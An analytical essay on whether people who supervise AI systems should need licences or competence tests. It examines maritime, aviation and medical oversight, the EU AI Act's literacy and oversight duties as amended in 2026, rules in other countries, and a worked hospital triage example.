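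Crew who manage an autonomous ship, on board or from a remote centre, should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions and override it, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first-ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026). This is a good description of competence in supervising an AI system, but it needs an accompanying test. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* notes that the master remains responsible for the ship even when ashore. The master should be on board if anyone else is, according to The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO*.

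The code's only provision on training is that countries "may" consider the existing standards for seafarers when they fill posts in remote centres. Those standards fit the job badly. Ships' officers have to revalidate their certificates every five years, usually by showing twelve months at sea in that time. Someone who controls ships from an office gets no time at sea, so each country will have to decide whether shifts ashore count as equivalent. A career at sea may also give an officer a feel for the ship's motion that a screen cannot convey, and nobody yet knows how much that matters for remote work.

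European aviation is at an earlier stage. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began consulting on technical specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply this general framework to each field of aviation. An EASA planning document lists the regulations on licences for aircrew and air traffic controllers among those related to the project.

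EASA warns in a paper submitted to the UN's civil aviation body that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and lists training, alerting, override and recovery as parts of a workable role. In a draft concept paper, the agency extends its guidance to operations in which the person is remote or absent. These proposals do not yet change what a pilot must do to keep a type rating.

### Should AI supervisors need a licence?

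The case for extending licences to people who supervise AI systems rests on four premises:

1. The task is stable, so that what people learn stays true until their next test.
2. Experts know the dangerous failures and what to do about them.
3. Examiners can test how well a person handles those failures.
4. The authority can identify everyone who does the task.

If all four conditions are met and a mistake can cause serious harm, a licence can keep out people who would fail to prevent that harm. Airline flying meets the conditions well, but not perfectly. Three Mile Island showed that licensing may not prevent an accident if knowledge of a dangerous failure does not reach the examiners.

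The remote driver's job is the closest to a pilot's. Traffic rules change slowly, and engineers know the job's main hazards, such as a delayed signal or a frozen picture. An examiner can reproduce both in a simulator and measure how soon the driver brakes. The employer also knows who is at the controls. I think there is a strong case for requiring a licence with a practical test, and Germany's lack of one is hard to defend. The case is weaker for remote assistants, because much of their work involves situations that the vehicle's designers did not foresee.

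A radiologist who supervises an AI tool that detects bleeds on scans is just as easy to identify, and a hospital can test her with planted errors. Her task is less stable, because an update or a new scanner can change which bleeds the tool misses. Experts know some of the tool's weaknesses, such as scans taken after surgery, but will discover others only in use. She already has a medical licence, and adding an AI rating to it would provide most of what a separate AI licence could.

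American mammography rules come close to such a rating. A doctor who reads mammograms must have read at least 960 examinations in the past two years, and needs eight hours of training before working alone with a new imaging technique. An authority could treat a new AI tool the same way. But the rules set minimums only for examinations and hours, not for the share of cancers the doctor finds, so the rating should also include a test.

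The argument fails at almost every step for an office worker who uses a chatbot. She may ask about a supplier's contract one day and a spreadsheet the next, so there is no single task to teach. Experts know that chatbots invent facts, but recognising an invented notice period takes different knowledge from recognising an invented tax rule. An examiner could test whether she looks up sources, but little else that would apply to all her work. Finally, hundreds of millions of people use chatbots at work, many without telling their employer.

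A competence requirement makes more sense when it is attached to a dangerous power than to the use of AI. For example, if an employee sets up an AI agent that can pay invoices, her employer knows who has access to the bank account and can require a test before granting that access to anyone's agent. This internal authorisation has most of the same parts as a public licence, and the employer can withdraw it quickly.

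### Cost, barriers to entry and changing systems

Critics object first that licensing is expensive. The expense rules out a general licence for chatbot users, but it is a weak argument against licensing jobs in which a single error can kill. Suppose a licence costs $3,000 a year for each person. Licensing a remote driver is worthwhile if it cuts her yearly chance of causing a serious crash, with $10 million of harm, by more than 3 in 10,000. For an office worker whose typical mistake costs $300, a licence would have to prevent more than ten mistakes a year.

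Licences also keep capable people out, and existing licence holders gain from the lack of competition. The White House report *Occupational Licensing* (2015) found that stricter licensing went with better quality in only 2 of the 12 studies it reviewed, while prices usually rose. Most of those studies compared stricter with looser rules in occupations that already had rules, so they are weaker evidence about the effects of introducing a first test. The licensing of midwives in the early twentieth-century United States is a closer parallel. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that it reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 per cent.

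A shortage of supervisors could also make oversight worse. If a licensing requirement removes a third of them and the volume of work stays the same, each remaining supervisor has to check 50 per cent more outputs and may miss more errors. The best protection is to test the skill itself and admit anyone who passes, with or without a degree. An authority should also calculate how many supervisors the work needs before it sets a date for the requirement.

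The most serious objection is that AI systems change faster than courses. The IMO expects its binding code in 2032, and developers will have replaced today's systems many times by then. Aviation partly addresses this problem by separating the licence from the type rating. For AI, the licence can cover general skills, such as checking an output against independent evidence, while a short course and test cover each new version. Germany's yearly training for helpers already has to cover major changes to the vehicle.

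An authority can also delay changes to a system. Under the German regulation, a manufacturer that changes an approved driverless vehicle needs permission before anyone uses the change on the road, which leaves time to retrain staff. A hospital could write a similar delay into its contract with the supplier of a scan tool. A chatbot's users usually can't delay a change, since the provider can replace the model overnight.

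Neither answer helps with a failure nobody has discovered, because an instructor cannot teach it and an examiner cannot test for it. A licence for the new version would then certify only that the supervisor could handle the old version's mistakes. The hospital should keep the old version, or have a second radiologist read every scan unaided, until it has tested the update on its own scans and found where the update fails.

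## What AI law and professional rules require

General AI laws and professional rules apply to far more people than the licensing systems for pilots and reactor operators, but they require much less of each person. They often require training and sometimes competence, but hardly ever a test. For example, an office worker who uses a chatbot needs no licence, but European Union law has covered her since February 2025 through a duty on her employer.

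### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use one under their own authority. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, binds both providers and deployers of AI systems. It covers their staff and anyone else, such as a contractor, who operates or uses an AI system on their behalf. It applies to every kind of AI system, including ordinary chatbots.

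Articles 14 and 26(2) of the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

Cabral (2025), a legal commentator, warns against confusing Article 4 with Article 26(2). Article 4 is about a reasonable understanding of the organisation's AI systems and a general knowledge of AI's benefits and dangers. A recruiter with that knowledge may still be unable to tell when a tool has ranked an applicant unfairly.

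All three duties fall on organisations or on self-employed people who use AI in their work. An employee who never learns to check the tool breaks none of them, and no authority can withdraw her right to use it, whereas an aviation authority can withdraw a pilot's licence.

### The old and new Article 4

A regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI amended Article 4 of the AI Act on 27 July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old and new text together.

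| | Old Article 4 | New Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisation must do | Take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | Take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" |
| Whose literacy counts | Staff and others who operate or use AI systems on its behalf | The same people |
| What it must take into account | Their knowledge, experience, education and training; where they will use the system; the people affected | The same factors |
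| Level that people must reach | "Sufficient", which the Act did not define | The organisation need not guarantee any specific level for any individual |
| What public bodies must do | Nothing under this article | The Commission and member states must support organisations; the Commission must publish practical examples; the European AI Board must adopt recommendations |

"Support" has replaced "ensure", and the word "sufficient" has gone. The old duty already required only an organisation's best efforts, so an employer whose staff learned little from a sensible course had not necessarily broken it. 9am (2026), a website for freelancers, repeats a legal commentator's view that a duty to achieve results has become a duty to make an effort, which exaggerates the change.

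The old wording did give employers a target, though. Suppose 100 employees take a course on chatbots, and a quiz then shows that 40 of them still think a chatbot looks up every fact it states. Under the old article, the employer would have had to do more if it reasonably could, because those 40 lacked sufficient literacy. Now it can reply that the course supported their development and that nobody had to reach a particular level. An employer that never sets a quiz can defend itself even more easily, because it has no evidence that the course failed.

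Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the European Commission proposed replacing the binding AI literacy duty on organisations with a framework led by the Commission and member states. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed. The European Parliament wanted to keep a binding duty but lower it to supporting the improvement of AI literacy, and the final text is close to Parliament's version.

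The EU's data protection bodies also opposed removing the duty. In a joint opinion, EDPB and EDPS (2026) recommended that any new duty on governments add to the responsibilities of the organisations that develop and use AI rather than replace them. This seems right for AI literacy that is specific to a workplace. A government can explain that chatbots invent facts, but only the employer would know if its staff were pasting customers' medical details into one.

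In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lawmakers explained that they softened the duty because they considered a strict one unsuitable for some organisations and an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. They referred to data on this burden but gave no figures. The old article already let a bakery that writes adverts with a chatbot do less than a bank that scores loans, so the complaint may have been as much about uncertainty as about cost.

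The weaker duty may not reduce safety much, because there is little evidence that literacy courses help people catch errors. It could improve safety if employers spent the money on training for particular tasks instead, but the new article doesn't require this.

### Proof and penalties

An employer needs very little formal proof to comply with Article 4. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, states in its guidance *AI literacy* that the article does not require a certificate, a standard course or a company AI officer. The regulator recommends that organisations record what each measure covered, how long it lasted and who took part. It also recommends evaluating whether the measures met their objectives and offering refresher training as systems change.

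The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, written for the old article, warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be ineffective and insufficient. That is still sensible advice, although an employer could now argue more easily that it had done something to support literacy.

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products meet EU rules, are responsible for enforcing Article 4, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. They were due to start enforcing it on 2 August 2026, and 9am quotes a Commission statement that they could impose penalties. The Austrian regulator RTR noted before the amendment that the AI Act itself sets no fine for breaching Article 4, so any penalty depends on national law. The Act does allow fines for breaching Article 26, of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide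 turnover, whichever is higher.

Civil claims may matter more than fines. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, particularly if somebody is harmed. A customer's lawyer could ask why nobody had told the employee that the system can generate false information. Attendance records would be a weak answer if the course had not covered the system that caused the harm.

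### What Article 14 asks of the system's provider

Article 14 contains the Act's fullest description of a supervisor's work. In the text published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables supervisors to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
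- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

The list covers much of what a competent supervisor needs to know and do, but it omits keeping skills current and being able to do the task oneself. For example, a provider could satisfy every item for a recruiter who doesn't know what makes a good engineer.

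The item on automation bias is unusual because lawmakers have written a psychological finding into a product rule. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the screen but cannot stop an employer from giving each recruiter 500 applications a day. Awareness may also achieve little, since Skitka's training on the bias reduced only errors of commission.

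Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. The separation matters, since Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A second check would be as valuable to a person detained at the border because of a false match as to anyone else.

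### Competence without a standard

Article 26(2) comes closest to a real competence requirement because it requires the supervisor to be competent. Since competence and training are listed separately, an attendance certificate should not be enough to prove both. The article also requires the supervisor to have authority, which excludes anyone who can see an error but is not allowed to correct it.

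However, the Act does not define competence or set a pass mark, a minimum level of experience or a date for retesting. The European Commission's *Article 26* leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures specified by the provider. An employer can therefore set its own standard, test its own staff and judge whether they meet it.

The softer Article 4 does not remove the need for AI literacy among people who supervise high-risk systems. The preamble to the original Act describes an adequate level of AI literacy as part of the competence these supervisors need. An employer would therefore have a poor argument if it relied on the new Article 4 to excuse a supervisor who lacks it.

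*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), from the policy institute Interface, proposes to fill the gap by dividing staff into three tiers. Everyone gets general awareness training. People whose jobs require AI also learn how their systems fail and how to verify the output. For people who operate or oversee high-risk systems, the employer also documents an assessment of their competence and reviews it at least once a year and whenever the system changes. A recruiter who moved from drafting adverts with a chatbot to overseeing a tool that ranks applicants would move up a tier, regardless of her seniority.

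Interface advises against a certificate for AI literacy until there is a validated way to measure it. Its brief cites a 2024 review which found that existing literacy scales were built for students and the general public, and that few had passed more than basic checks of validity. A certificate based on such a scale could easily reward people for remembering definitions. Even without a general scale, employers can already test supervisors by planting errors in the system they oversee.

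### Later dates and missing guidance

Most duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26(2), were due to apply from August 2026. According to Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026), the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as a tool for ranking applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission had wanted to link the start date to when technical standards became available, with the duties applying by these dates at the latest. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* that the Council and the Parliament's committees preferred fixed dates.

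Late standards were one reason for the delay. Under the Act, a provider that follows an official European standard can presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements, including those on oversight. Such standards will help authorities judge a system's design, but not whether an employer's staff are competent to supervise it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to decide what competence their staff need and to keep evidence of it, but lets each organisation set the level.

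The European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, had not yet developed its recommendations on AI literacy when the amendment took effect, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). Interface notes that the Commission updated its questions and answers on 27 July 2026 and keeps a collection of organisations' literacy practices. These examples can help an employer design a course, but an organisation's description of its own training is not evidence that the training works.

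### Rules in other countries

Interface describes the EU's AI literacy duty as the only binding duty of its kind that applies across a whole economy. Other governments have mostly offered courses. The United Kingdom aims to train 10 million workers by 2030 through partnerships with technology companies. People who complete approved short courses earn a government-backed digital badge. China has concentrated on schools. An American executive order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships but does not require employers to take part.

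Governments have set firmer rules for their own staff. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to make sure people who operate "high-impact" AI have enough training to interpret and act on its output and to manage the risks. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The training should be periodic and specific to the product and its use. These requirements are more precise than Article 26(2). Agencies that do not meet the minimum practices are supposed to stop using the system unless they obtain a waiver, but each agency decides how often to train people and how to assess them. In its previous memorandum, from 2024, the budget office had also named automation bias as a problem that training should combat.

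Canada's federal directive on automated decisions, first issued in 2019, ties training to how much harm a decision could do. The requirements range from no training at the lowest of four levels to recurrent courses at the highest, where there must also be a way to verify that staff have completed them. Scaling the requirement to the harm is sensible, but even at the highest level the directive requires verifying only that staff completed the courses.

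The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, goes further in one respect, because its January 2023 version requires the armed services to train operators and commanders to understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do under realistic operational conditions. The Patriot crews in Iraq lacked this kind of training. Such training still depends on someone foreseeing those conditions. The directive also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, so the armed services cannot treat training as a substitute for design.

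South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer high-impact AI, or products and services based on it, to have people manage and oversee it. The Act itself does not specify what those people must know or how to test them. On this point it is less demanding than Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires overseers to have competence and authority.

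American states have passed many AI laws, but few require training. One exception is a 2025 Texas law, which requires state and local government employees who use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties to complete certified AI training every year. Compliance is easy to verify, but the requirement depends on how much employees use a computer rather than on how much harm they could do with AI. It covers a clerk who spends all day on spreadsheets but might miss an inspector who relies on a risk score and uses a computer for only an hour a day.

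In California, a human reviewer's competence helps determine whether the state's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply. The regulations, which companies must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company's technology falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions are a good short definition of a supervisor, but they also give companies a strong reason to claim that their reviewers are competent, and the regulations set no test that would expose a false claim.

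### Lawyers and courts

Unlike the AI Act, professional rules bind the individual. In July 2024 the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, on lawyers' use of generative AI. It advises that lawyers need not become AI experts but must have a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limits of the particular tool they use, a standard the lawyer in the Avianca case would not have met.

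Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, so a summary of a contract she has already read needs less checking than legal research for a court filing. Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervising lawyers must make sure that their staff are trained to use it properly. The opinion advises against charging clients for time spent learning a tool that the lawyer will use regularly. The opinion is advisory, but state authorities that discipline lawyers can draw on it.

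Courts have since made rules for their own staff. Under a policy New York's court system adopted in October 2025, judges and employees must complete training before they use generative AI, and may use only approved tools. California courts that allowed generative AI had to adopt policies by December 2025 requiring users to take reasonable steps to verify its output. New York's training requirement ensures that people hear the warning before they start, but California's verification requirement more directly addresses the usual fault in cases of invented citations, which is not checking the output.

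Some American judges also require lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI-generated material in a filing. This requirement doesn't train lawyers to look up cases, but it may prompt a hurried lawyer to do so, and it makes it harder for her to plead ignorance afterwards.

### Doctors

Medical regulators have mostly relied on doctors' existing duties. Britain's General Medical Council requires doctors to work within the limits of their competence, and holds them responsible for the decisions they make with AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, took a similar position on responsibility in 2024. Responsibility gives doctors a reason to check an AI system's output, but does not ensure that they have the ability or time to do so.

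In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance is voluntary, and its recommendations include staff training. Hospitals would find it much harder to ignore if the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has drawn up an AI curriculum for its field. A specialist society is well placed to do this because its members know what a missed polyp looks like and which findings detection tools tend to get wrong. But the society cannot stop untrained endoscopists from using these tools, and only a hospital or medical regulator could make the curriculum compulsory.

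### Example: a hospital with an AI triage tool

Suppose an EU hospital's emergency department buys an AI triage tool. The tool uses each arriving patient's symptoms and vital signs to assign one of five levels of urgency. A nurse can change the level, and doctors then see patients in order of urgency. The most dangerous error is to rate a seriously ill patient too low, because she may then wait for hours.

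The AI Act lists emergency triage systems as high-risk. A nurse who checks the system's ratings is a supervisor, while a doctor who simply takes the next patient in the queue is a relying user. Article 4 covers both, but Article 26(2) covers only the nurse and anyone else the hospital assigns to oversee the system.

| | What it demands | Evidence of compliance | What it does not test |
|---|---|---|---|
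| Article 4, on the hospital | Measures to support the literacy of nurses, doctors and other users | Course content, attendance records, reasons for choosing the course | Whether anyone learned to recognise a wrong rating |
| Article 14, on the tool's provider | A design that lets nurses understand, monitor, override and stop the tool | Design records, instructions, trials of the screen with users | Whether nurses use these controls well on a busy night |
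| Article 26(2), on the hospital | Supervisors with competence, training, authority and support | Named supervisors on each shift, training records, written power to override, any assessment of skill | Whether they meet a common standard, since none exists |

The hospital has to comply with Article 4 now. It should plan to meet Article 26(2) by December 2027, the date for stand-alone systems. The tool may also be a medical device, in which case the later date of August 2028 could apply, but waiting until then would be legally risky and would delay something the hospital's patients need anyway.

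Medical device law may also change what the provider has to do. Under the amended Act, the Commission can limit overlapping requirements where product law gives equal or better protection. That power covers Article 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital would still need competent supervisors even if the Commission relaxed the rules on the tool's design.

"Support" is the hardest requirement in Article 26(2) to prove. Suppose 80 patients arrive during an eight-hour shift. Before the hospital introduced an AI triage tool, two nurses shared the work and had 12 minutes for each patient. Now one nurse does it and has 6 minutes. If an independent assessment takes 8 minutes, she can assess only 60 of the 80 patients. If the tool rates 4 of the 80 too low and she cannot tell in advance which, on average one of the 4 will be among the 20 she does not assess, and she will miss that patient however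 skilled she is. The Act sets no minimum time, so the hospital could have impeccable training records and still argue that 6 minutes was enough.

Article 26 gives the hospital a way to check how well the oversight works, though it does not require the check. Deployers must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. The hospital could draw 1,000 patients from those logs and ask senior clinicians to rate each one's urgency from the information available on arrival, without seeing the tool's or the nurse's rating. If the clinicians found that the tool had rated 50 patients too low and the nurses had corrected 20 of those ratings, the nurses would be catching 40 per cent of these errors. The same sample would show how often nurses changed a correct rating, but it would contain too few of the tool's errors to assess any one nurse.
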